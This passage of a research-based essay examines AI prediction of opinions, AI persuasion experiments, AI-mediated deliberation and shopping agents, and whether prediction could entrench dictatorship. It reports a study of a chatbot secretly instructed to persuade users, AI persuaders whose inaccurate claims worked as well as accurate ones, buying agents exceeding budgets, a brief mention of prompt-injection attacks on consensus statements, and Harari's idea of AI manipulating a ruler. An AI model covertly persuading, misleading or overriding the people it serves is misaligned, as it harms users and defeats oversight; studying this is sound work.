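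A newspaper or a mayor can act on the citywide figure alone, but police looking for opponents and shops setting personal prices need accurate predictions for individuals. Suppose the police want to find the tenth of residents most hostile to the mayor, so they select the tenth with the highest hostility estimates from the twins. Suppose also that actual hostility and the twins' estimates both follow a bell curve.

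| Correlation between estimate and reality | People on the list who belong there |
|---|---|
| 0 (names drawn at random) | 10 in 100 |
| 0.20 (average in the Columbia tests) | 17 in 100 |
| 0.64 (Park's best prompted twins on survey questions with ordered answers) | 42 in 100 |

The 0.64 comes from a measure that corrects for coarse answer scales, so it is somewhat generous. Reaching it also took two hours of frank conversation with each person, and people who fear the police may not be frank. In the Columbia tests, twins did worse than average on political questions and on questions where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer. Organizers are much rarer than one resident in ten.

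Current models therefore help more with the uses of prediction that citizens and rivals need most. But a ruler who wants to know the general mood benefits from the same estimates, and he can keep his copy secret.

### Whose opinions the models predict well

The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The remaining gap was no larger than the difference in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers.

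Prompts with less information produce larger errors. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that simulated surveys estimated American opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost unanimous. Pew has a stake in this finding because it surveys real people, but Park's data show a similar distortion. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.57 among those simulated from demographic facts. A government or newspaper relying on such a poll would think its country much more polarized than it is.

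Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues summarize their *Nature* study in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority. They examined 38 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. They asked GPT-5.5 the same political questions in that language and in English. The less open a country's media, the more often GPT-5.5 gave answers more favorable to its rulers in the local language than in English.

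Waight and colleagues studied China in more detail to find out why. In a typical training set collected from the web, text from Chinese state-coordinated media was 41 times more common than text from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could also reproduce passages of state media, which suggests that their developers had not filtered it out. The retrained Llama model that came to describe China as democratic was part of this research. Adding state media to its training affected its answers more in Chinese than in English. The researchers caution that the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state media in ordinary training, because the most recent training documents influence a model most.

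The study measured how models describe governments and did not test how well they predict citizens' views. But a model asked to answer in Vietnamese as a Vietnamese farmer draws on the same training text, and its answers may repeat praise that people wrote out of fear, which would be preference falsification across a whole language's text. This might mislead a ruler, as Farrell and colleagues expect, but he can check the model's answers with secret polls and informers. Opponents who tried to publish an estimate of public opinion would often have only the model, which would tend to understate how many people oppose him.

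### From predicting opinions to changing them

The evidence from 2026 suggests that chatbots can be very persuasive, but that this has little to do with predicting the listener's opinions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the tests of opinion, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in rating relative to that of people who had chatted about an unrelated subject.

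| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after training with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

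The AI was more persuasive than the trained debaters mostly because it said more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

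Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign could still benefit if the conversations took place shortly before a vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways such systems could concentrate influence. Rich organizations may be able to afford better systems than their rivals. Even if everyone has the same systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions a model will argue for. But a small charity could now have an advocate as good as those of a much richer opponent.

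Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were simply using a chatbot. They built one with web search and other common features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

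Eight weeks of this changed participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view, which changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

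Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only 3.4 percent of the treatment group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Rarity explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion, because even among the people the chatbot did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open chat.

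In one part of the experiment, the researchers predicted how many openings each participant would provide by rerunning that person's earlier conversations with the secret instruction. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. Earlier research on matching messages to individual voters has also found modest gains.

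Participants who used the altered chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This is a check on a company whose customers can switch to another chatbot. Outsiders could also detect a hidden instruction by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. Both checks would be weaker in a country where the government blocks foreign chatbots and punishes people who publish such comparisons.

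The study may understate what a determined company could do, because the secret instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the model itself to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. It may also overstate a company's influence, because the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to chat.

Outside experiments, there is little sign yet that AI has changed many votes. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's strong results in studies have not carried over into the real world. Some U.S. campaigns use AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading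 a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods, but that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

### What prediction costs, and who has the data

A ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a simulated one costs very little. Interview transcripts in Park's study averaged 6,491 words. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million words, having a model read one transcript costs about 3 cents, 1,000 cost about $32, and a million cost about $32,000.

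Collecting the transcripts is far more expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. At that rate, paying 1,000 people would cost $60,000, and paying a city of a million would cost $60 million. A tenants' association might raise $60,000 with a grant, but hardly anyone would pay $60 million, and many residents would refuse to take part.

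Simulating groups does not require personal data on that scale. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. On familiar kinds of opinion surveys, about 6 in 100 responses would have to change for its estimates to match the real answers, which makes it as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5. On new questions Claude did better, with an error of 3.3 in 100 compared with the simulator's 4.7. Some of this accuracy comes from how similar the groups are. On one set of questions withheld from its training, the simulator's error was 4.5 in 100, compared with 5.6 for assigning every group the national figure.

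For predicting individuals, personal data matter more than the choice of model. In Park's study, replacing demographic facts with interviews and survey answers raised Claude's accuracy by 12.4 points. With the same interviews and surveys, an open-weight model that the researchers had not fine-tuned was 3.8 points less accurate than Claude. Conventional decision trees, trained on demographics and other survey answers, almost equalled Claude at 72.6 percent. Anyone can download the open-weight model, but few organizations have detailed records on millions of people.

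Investors seem to expect simulations of individuals to become valuable. Peng and colleagues report that Simile raised $100 million and that other companies selling simulated respondents have valuations of around $1 billion. These companies usually have to recruit people and pay them for their data, while a messaging service or a state with access to private messages already has far more text about each person.

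People's own writing may be less useful than an interview. In the personality tests in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, which used such writing, GPT-4 came closest to capturing individuals, but only for some traits. Park and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence that a record of someone's everyday computer use, shared with her consent, can accurately predict her later behavior. An employer, a phone maker or a police force could collect such a record without paying for interviews.

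## Prediction in the hands of citizens and customers, 2018 to 2026

A record of someone's everyday behavior helps an employer or a police force predict what she will do, but she could also use it herself. With a model of her preferences, she could tell officials what she wants, compare prices or bargain with a landlord. Supporters of this idea argue that citizens and customers have more power than they use, because few people have time to study every bill or visit every shop.

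### A digital twin for every voter

In 2018 César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on the bills before parliament. He argues in *Augmented Democracy* that direct online voting has mostly failed because people lack the time for it. Madrid let its residents help decide how to spend 30 million euros, yet only a few proposals there received more than a few dozen votes.

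In Hidalgo's design, a citizen answers questionnaires and corrects her digital twin when it guesses wrong. She can also add records of her reading or purchases. She keeps the data on her own computer or with a provider she chooses, as people do with email, and picks the prediction program from an open market. No single company would hold everyone's data. Hidalgo concedes that such a system would be harder to improve than a platform like Facebook, whose owner can update it all at once.

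He proposes only unofficial trials, in which a citizen would see her own twin's votes and the public would see the totals. In the park example, the totals would show opponents of the sale how many they are, as the newspaper's estimate does, but the council would still decide.

### A test on Brazilian volunteers

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the volunteers, describing each volunteer by facts such as age, education and political leaning, and then used the models to predict the other half's choices.

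Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, was right 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were usually more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. They were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time about choices between two policies of the same candidate, which people cannot express by voting for a party. Newer models would probably do better.

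However, two volunteers with the same description would have received the same predicted votes, so each twin represented a type of voter, much like Simulmatics' 480 types. Only some of the later tests added a person's own earlier choices.

The models helped more with estimating the whole group's choices. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30 percent of the variation between policies in how often the whole group chose them. Adding predictions of some of the others' choices, made by a model fine-tuned on those 13 people, raised the figure to about 75 percent. A tenants' association that can afford only a tiny survey would gain more from this than a ministry that can afford a large one.

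All six models predicted left-wing volunteers better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than other people. This could change the result of a vote by twins.

| | Real support for the park sale | Support if twins are 80% accurate for everyone | Support if twins are 80% accurate for the left and 65% for the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning half | 30% | 38% | 38% |
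| Right-leaning half | 80% | 68% | 59% |
| Whole city | 55% | 53% | 48.5% |

Errors that affect everyone equally shrink the majority but don't reverse it. In the last column, most residents want the sale, but it fails because the twins lose more of the right's votes than of the left's. Some citizens therefore have, in effect, less than one vote, even though each has one twin.

Gudiño and colleagues also found that a model's choice between two policies could depend on which one the prompt listed first. They concluded that the models of 2024 were not ready for real use.

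Citizens could also use prediction to check on politicians. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) modeled Swiss political parties using their lawmakers' records to examine whether simulated debates among the lawmakers capture a wider range of opinions than the parties' official communications do.

### Writing the options as well as choosing among them

Someone still has to write the bills that digital twins vote on. Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union offered only staying or leaving, so voters could not choose a compromise that more of them might have liked. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new options and predict how each participant would rate them.

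Suppose 100 residents write down their views on the park, and the city wants five statements that each represent 20 of them. The model first writes the statement that some group of 20 would like best, measuring a group's approval by its least satisfied member. It predicts how everyone would rate the statement, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside. It then repeats these steps with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement.

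If the model does both jobs perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 or more residents would all give at least 5 out of 6 to a proposal to lease the park instead of selling it, then at least one of them must receive a statement that she rates 5 or higher. The same holds for every other statement that anyone could write, including those nobody thought of.

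The proof starts from the first round in which the program assigns a statement to any member of the group that wants a lease. The whole group was still unassigned before that round, so the program could have chosen the lease proposal and satisfied 20 people at level 5. It always chooses the statement whose least satisfied supporter is happiest, so everyone it assigns in that round, including the group member, must be satisfied at level 5 or above.

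The guarantee protects a group of 20 from being ignored completely, but 19 of its members might still receive statements they dislike, and a group of 19 has no protection. Choosing the number of statements is a political decision, because a city that asks for two instead of five raises the minimum size of a protected group from 20 to 50.

Real models also make mistakes. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how 100 Americans would rate statements about abortion, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 percent of the time. The program then condensed the participants' views into five statements, which the researchers showed to 100 new people. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Americans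 have argued about abortion for decades, so a model can draw on plenty of text about it, but it would have much less to draw on for a question about a local park.

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that a version of the guarantee survives imperfect predictions and weakens gradually as the errors grow. Their version also limits the total length of the statements and divides the space in proportion to support. If nine residents in ten oppose the sale, opposition gets nine tenths of the words, whereas two statements of equal length, one for each side, would make the city look evenly split.

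### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to write a statement that a whole group can accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, in effect simulating an election.

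The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner. The program revises it, and the participants choose between the old and new versions. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, the results suggested that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred the program's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 percent of comparisons, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The program produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterward. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British population and found similar results.

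The machine uses predictions only to narrow the list of statements, and people then vote on those that remain. If the model misjudges a member's preferences, she can still vote against a bad statement, but she can't vote for a good one that the simulated election has removed.

Whoever runs the machine can also adjust how much weight it gives minority opinions. At first the machine weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but it gave minorities extra weight after participants submitted criticisms. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could do this on purpose by changing the voting rule. Some people would welcome the extra protection for minorities, but it would be harder to justify if the participants did not know about it.

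Critics object that participants have little contact with one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that they cannot interact directly, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Some people may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans that found people less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, even a perfectly fair program will produce a compromise only among people who trust it.

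### Agents that deliberate without their users

Reading and criticizing statements still takes time, so some developers have an AI agent take part in the discussion in the person's place. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and then joins debates on its own. It writes an opinion for her, proposes compromises and ranks the ones other agents propose. She can change anything it has done.

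The agents made their users sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the model's own tendencies are a likely cause of the similarity.

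Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one, although the site sent weekly emails asking them to check. Some may have been satisfied, but the people with the least time, whom the site is meant to help, are the least likely to notice a mistake. Correcting an agent's notes does not change the debates it has already joined.

People may delegate decisions too readily even without AI. In liquid democracy, voters can delegate their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites experiments in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups made worse decisions than they would have by simple majority vote. If many people delegated to the same capable AI agent, that agent could hold a large share of the votes.

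### A prediction is not a vote

Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish between using predictions as evidence and making them part of the decision procedure. As evidence, predictions could help officials find likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and justify a proposal. Lim and Savulescu consider the worries about such uses legitimate but manageable. AI Frontiers argues that representatives now learn very little about their constituents from occasional elections, a few conversations and polls.

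The case for using predictions as evidence depends on their accuracy, and recent tests on policy questions are discouraging. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions from national surveys. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The simulation correctly predicted which of two groups supported a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

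Jang and colleagues then let simulated citizens debate in groups of six, and about a third to a half changed sides. But with five of the six models tested, the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, so the agents had mostly not persuaded one another. Agents based on 498 participants in a 2017 Korean deliberation about two nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce how the participants' opinions changed. The simulations produced a wide range of arguments, and Jang and colleagues suggest using them for that. An official could use the simulations to learn which objections to prepare for, but not how many people hold each one.

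Better models may fix some of this, but even an accurate prediction would not be a vote. A voter can change her mind on the way to the polling station, vote against her own record to punish a mayor, or refuse to take part. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, by Revel and Pénigaud, calls it dangerously misguided to use such tools for binding decisions. People may also reject a policy they would have accepted if someone had asked for their views. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, argues that people judge policies partly by whether they feel consulted, and cites a Singaporean exercise that involved more than 200,000 people.

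Citizens who leave politics to their twins may also lose practice at it. One argument for deliberation is that people change their views after hearing other people's reasons, but on Habermolt the agents receive most of those reasons. Hidalgo hopes that the twins' votes would start debates instead of replacing them. Low and colleagues say that existing platforms, including their own, cannot yet show whether agents' actions change their users' opinions.

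### Choosing the question

Even a twin that never makes a mistake can only answer the question someone asks. Suppose the mayor's city has three equal groups of residents and three options for the park:

- Group 1 prefers selling to leasing, and leasing to keeping it.
- Group 2 prefers leasing to keeping, and keeping to selling.
- Group 3 prefers keeping to selling, and selling to leasing.

Of the three groups, two prefer selling to leasing, two prefer leasing to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling. If the mayor wants to sell, she can first hold a vote between leasing and keeping, which leasing wins, and then one between leasing and selling, which selling wins. If she had started with selling against keeping, selling would have lost the first vote. This problem is much older than AI, but a mayor without good polls would not know which order to choose. If she can privately query everyone's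 twins beforehand, accurate twins give her more power over the result.

Allowing citizens to propose options and run the same predictions would reduce this advantage, but the model would still have to be trustworthy. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection attacks on AI-written consensus statements, in which a participant words a submission so that the model amplifies one view or suppresses others. Using data from a 2023 British experiment, he found that reasoning made models more resistant to these attacks.

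Gudiño and colleagues argue that competition among hundreds of language models lowers the risk of manipulation because people can switch models. This works only if citizens can tell when a model has misrepresented them, and the low rate of corrections on Habermolt gives some reason to doubt that they can.

### Agents that search and bargain

In a market, a personal agent can help its user without anyone else's agreement. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $60 and another sells it for $50, but checking the second shop would take $15 worth of a customer's time, so she pays $60. If an agent can check for $1, she buys the $50 kettle, and the first shop must lower its price to keep customers like her.

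Peyman Shahidi and colleagues develop this argument in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because finding partners and making contracts in a market takes time and money. If AI agents make it cheaper to search, negotiate and write contracts, people might buy from many small suppliers what they now get from one large firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig instead predict larger firms, and both effects could occur at once because AI also makes large firms cheaper to manage. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents flood sellers with requests, and prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare. They treat the overall effect on welfare as an open question.

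When there is only one seller, an agent cannot find a better offer, but it may be able to hide its user's identity. The monopolist that knew what each of its three buyers would pay earned $19 and left them nothing. Without that knowledge, it charged everyone $6, and the buyers kept $4. Agents that bought anonymously could restore the $6 price, unless the seller refused to deal with them.

Simulated markets have shown that AI agents can be poor shoppers. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research built an artificial market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times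 as valuable to a seller as having a good product. In such a market, a large firm with fast servers would beat a small firm with a better product.

When both sides have agents, the deal also depends on how good each agent is. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain over consumer goods, and some models got significantly better deals for their users than others. Some buying agents also spent more than their budget.

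Anthropic ran a similar experiment with real goods, called Project Deal. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for them. In some runs, part of the group had the stronger model, Opus, and the rest had the weaker Haiku. Opus earned its users about $2.70 more per item as a seller and saved them about $2.45 as a buyer. The median price was $12, so a buyer with the weaker agent lost about a fifth of the price of a typical item. The people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as the others did. If people cannot tell that they are getting worse deals, they have little reason to switch to a better agent. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and a professional landlord would probably bargain harder.

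An agent also needs to know what its user wants. Ellis and Huang argue that written instructions work poorly mostly because people struggle to turn their preferences into prompts, so an agent would do better to offer its user a few choices and learn from the ones she makes. The company that supplies the agent may then hold a record of exactly how much she will pay. If sellers pay that company commissions, it has a reason to use the record against her. She is safer if she pays for the agent herself and can take her data to a competitor.

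Large platforms can also try to keep other companies' agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in Amazon's store for its user. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, which is unlikely to send customers elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can run

People who do not trust any company's agent could run their own, based on an open-weight model. If the model runs on a user's own computer, nobody can secretly change it, and the user doesn't have to send her preferences to the developer.

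In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. Closed models are not always better at predicting opinions. In the Brazilian test, the open-weight Llama 2 beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lag matters more in bargaining, where an agent needs to be as good as the one on the other side.

Citizens still depend on the organizations that release the models. Gudiño and colleagues tested Llama, which Meta released; Mistral, from a French company that relies on venture capital; and Falcon, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of the strongest Chinese models. Any of these developers could keep its next model closed, and a government could forbid companies to publish new ones. Copies that people had already downloaded would keep working, so a ban would harm bargaining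 agents more than opinion estimates, because the agents have to keep up with their opponents.

Downloading a model also does not reveal what its developer trained it on. Gudiño and colleagues point out that most of the open-weight models they tested had proprietary training data, which someone could have manipulated. A model that has learned to repeat a government's propaganda will do so even when a dissident runs it on their own laptop.

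### Predictions among a ruler's opponents

Under a dictatorship, people who dislike the ruler could use such a model to estimate how many others agree with them, without a free press or a polling company. In the ten-person example, the nine people who wanted a new government could have learned that there were nine of them.

The best evidence that such information changes behavior comes from ordinary surveys. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told some of them the true figure, and 32 percent of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the men who weren't told. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were more likely to have applied for a job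 outside the home.

Protest is riskier than signing up for a service, and the same kind of information can make people less likely to take part. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a 2016 march against the government and how many others they thought would go. Then they told some of the students how many others planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, apparently because they felt the march could succeed without them. Kuran's thresholds predict the opposite. But the march was legal and annual, and news of a large crowd may be more encouraging to people who expect the police to arrest a small one.

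A simulated estimate would have either effect only if people believed it. Dissidents could try the method from the Brazilian test, which needed only about 13 people, but those people had to be a random sample. Dissidents can safely question only people they trust, who are likely to share their views. Their sample would make the model overestimate the opposition, while training text full of official praise would bias the estimate the other way. Nobody could safely run a proper survey to find out which error was larger.

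Collecting the data would also be dangerous. A group that built twins of its members to predict who would march would create the list of names that the police want. Keeping each person's data on her own computer, as Hidalgo proposes, would make that list harder to steal, but the police could still seize the computers one at a time.

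## Could prediction help make concentrated power permanent? The argument from 2018 to 2026

If a dictator's police can seize dissidents' computers while his own software keeps improving, he might eventually become impossible to remove. The argument that AI could make such a regime permanent needs four premises:

1. Dictatorships have ended in only a few ways.
2. AI can block all of them.
3. Some ruler will get AI good enough to do this before he loses power.
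4. Nothing new will bring the regime down afterward, including the AI itself.

Nobody has observed a permanent regime, so the conclusion is a forecast. Most of the evidence concerns the second premise, and preference prediction can supply only part of what that premise requires.

### Five ways regimes have ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states end. Dictatorships in general can also fall when insiders defect or soldiers refuse orders.

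| How the regime ended | Example | What prediction could add | What else the ruler would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising | Tunisia, 2011 | Early identification of organizers, or timely concessions | People or machines to make arrests |
| Defection by insiders | Portugal, 1974, when army officers overthrew the government | Warning of a plot | Someone he trusts to run the monitoring |
| Refusal by soldiers or police | The Philippines, 1986 | A guess at which units will obey | Enough obedient units, or automated weapons |
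| Succession | Spain, after Franco's death in 1975 | A guess at what an heir will do in office | An heir who wants to keep the system |
| Defeat abroad | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Very little | Military strength |

Insiders are the greatest danger to a ruler personally. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. But a coup often replaces the ruler and leaves the regime in place, so these figures overstate how much coups threaten dictatorship itself.

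Soldiers' refusal does not always save a protest either. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent other units. Good predictions might have helped it identify him in advance, but it suppressed the protest without them.

A regime that prevents one cause of collapse is still exposed to the others. The average dictatorship in Frantz and colleagues' sample had a 3.7 percent chance of collapsing each year. In an invented breakdown, uprisings might account for 1.2 points of this, defections for 1.5, failed successions for 0.6 and defeat abroad for 0.4.

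| What AI prevents | Yearly risk that remains | Chance of lasting 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 47% | 2% | about 0 |
| Uprisings | 2.5% | 60% | 8% | about 0 |
| Uprisings and half of defections | 1.75% | 70% | 17% | about 0 |
| Uprisings and all defections | 1.0% | 82% | 37% | about 0 |
| Everything except defeat abroad | 0.4% | 92% | 67% | 2% |

A regime would need a yearly risk of falling of about 0.07 percent to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. Software that stopped every uprising would help a ruler enormously but leave his regime's yearly risk far above that. But the table assumes that the risks are constant and separate. A ruler with an automated army might become safe from protesters, mutinous soldiers and most plotters at once, and this possibility is the main reason to take the fear of permanent rule seriously.

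### Harari's two arguments

Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A dictatorship sends all information to one place, and in the twentieth century nobody there could process it fast enough. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet Union made bad economic decisions. Because machine learning improves with more data, Harari argues, a government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's records into one database would get better algorithms than a society that held partial records on a million.

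The weakest step in the argument is from more data to better decisions. Additional data bring diminishing improvements, and what frightened people say remains unreliable however many records are combined. Harari's own essay includes an example of what can go wrong. In 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" on Facebook beside a picture of himself and a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him once they noticed the mistake, but if nobody could question the system, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

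Harari later gave this problem more weight. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's interview with him before the 2024 US election, he still describes AI's centralizing effect as a prominent hypothesis. But he objects that AI makes mistakes too, and that a dictatorship has no courts, free press or elections to correct them.

He had also changed his mind about whether AI would obey people. In 2018 he expected that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". In the interview he calls it a subordinate that a dictator has no chance of controlling. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In a dictatorship, an AI would only have to manipulate one paranoid man. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI that had learned to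 manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

Harari's warning applies most directly to AI systems that pursue goals their owner did not intend, because a program that only ranks officials by loyalty lacks the armies and ambitions that Roman generals had. A ranking program can still endanger a ruler if an aide secretly adjusts the scores to turn him against honest advisers. In either case the ruler loses, but whoever gains control of him takes over a centralized state. Harari's later argument is a good reason for a dictator to be wary of AI, but much weaker evidence that dictatorship itself will end.

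### Predicting which general will turn

Insiders are in some ways easier for a ruler to watch than the public. Perhaps 200 people could organize a coup, which is few enough for officers to study each one. Plotters also make up a far larger share of 200 powerful officials than of a million citizens.

However, insiders know that the ruler is watching, and some of them run the surveillance. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner. Officials praise the ruler whatever they think of him, and generals meet other generals for work, whether or not they are loyal. The records a program could learn from also include false accusations and omit plotters who were never noticed.

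To predict officials' loyalty, the ruler would need data they cannot fake, such as records of their money, movements and private conversations. He would also need a reliable way to check past predictions, and an operator who gains nothing by protecting a friend or framing a rival. Molly Roberts's idea that machines could replace dishonest subordinates is plausible for counting protest posts, but a system that watches the security chief still needs someone to maintain it, and that person may work for the security chief.

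False positives also do more harm among insiders. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official values keeping his position for ten years at 1. A successful coup would double that value, and a plot would succeed four times in ten if nobody discovered it. Without monitoring, plotting is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so he stays loyal.

Now the ruler buys a program that wrongly flags a random 10 percent of loyal officials each year, and he dismisses everyone it flags. A loyal official has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9¹⁰). If a careful plotter has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection, plotting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. That is more than the 0.35 he can expect from loyalty, so the program gives a loyal official a reason to plot. If the program instead wrongly flagged 1 percent a year and caught nine plotters in ten, loyalty would be worth 0.90 and plotting 0.08, so he would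 have a reason to stay loyal.

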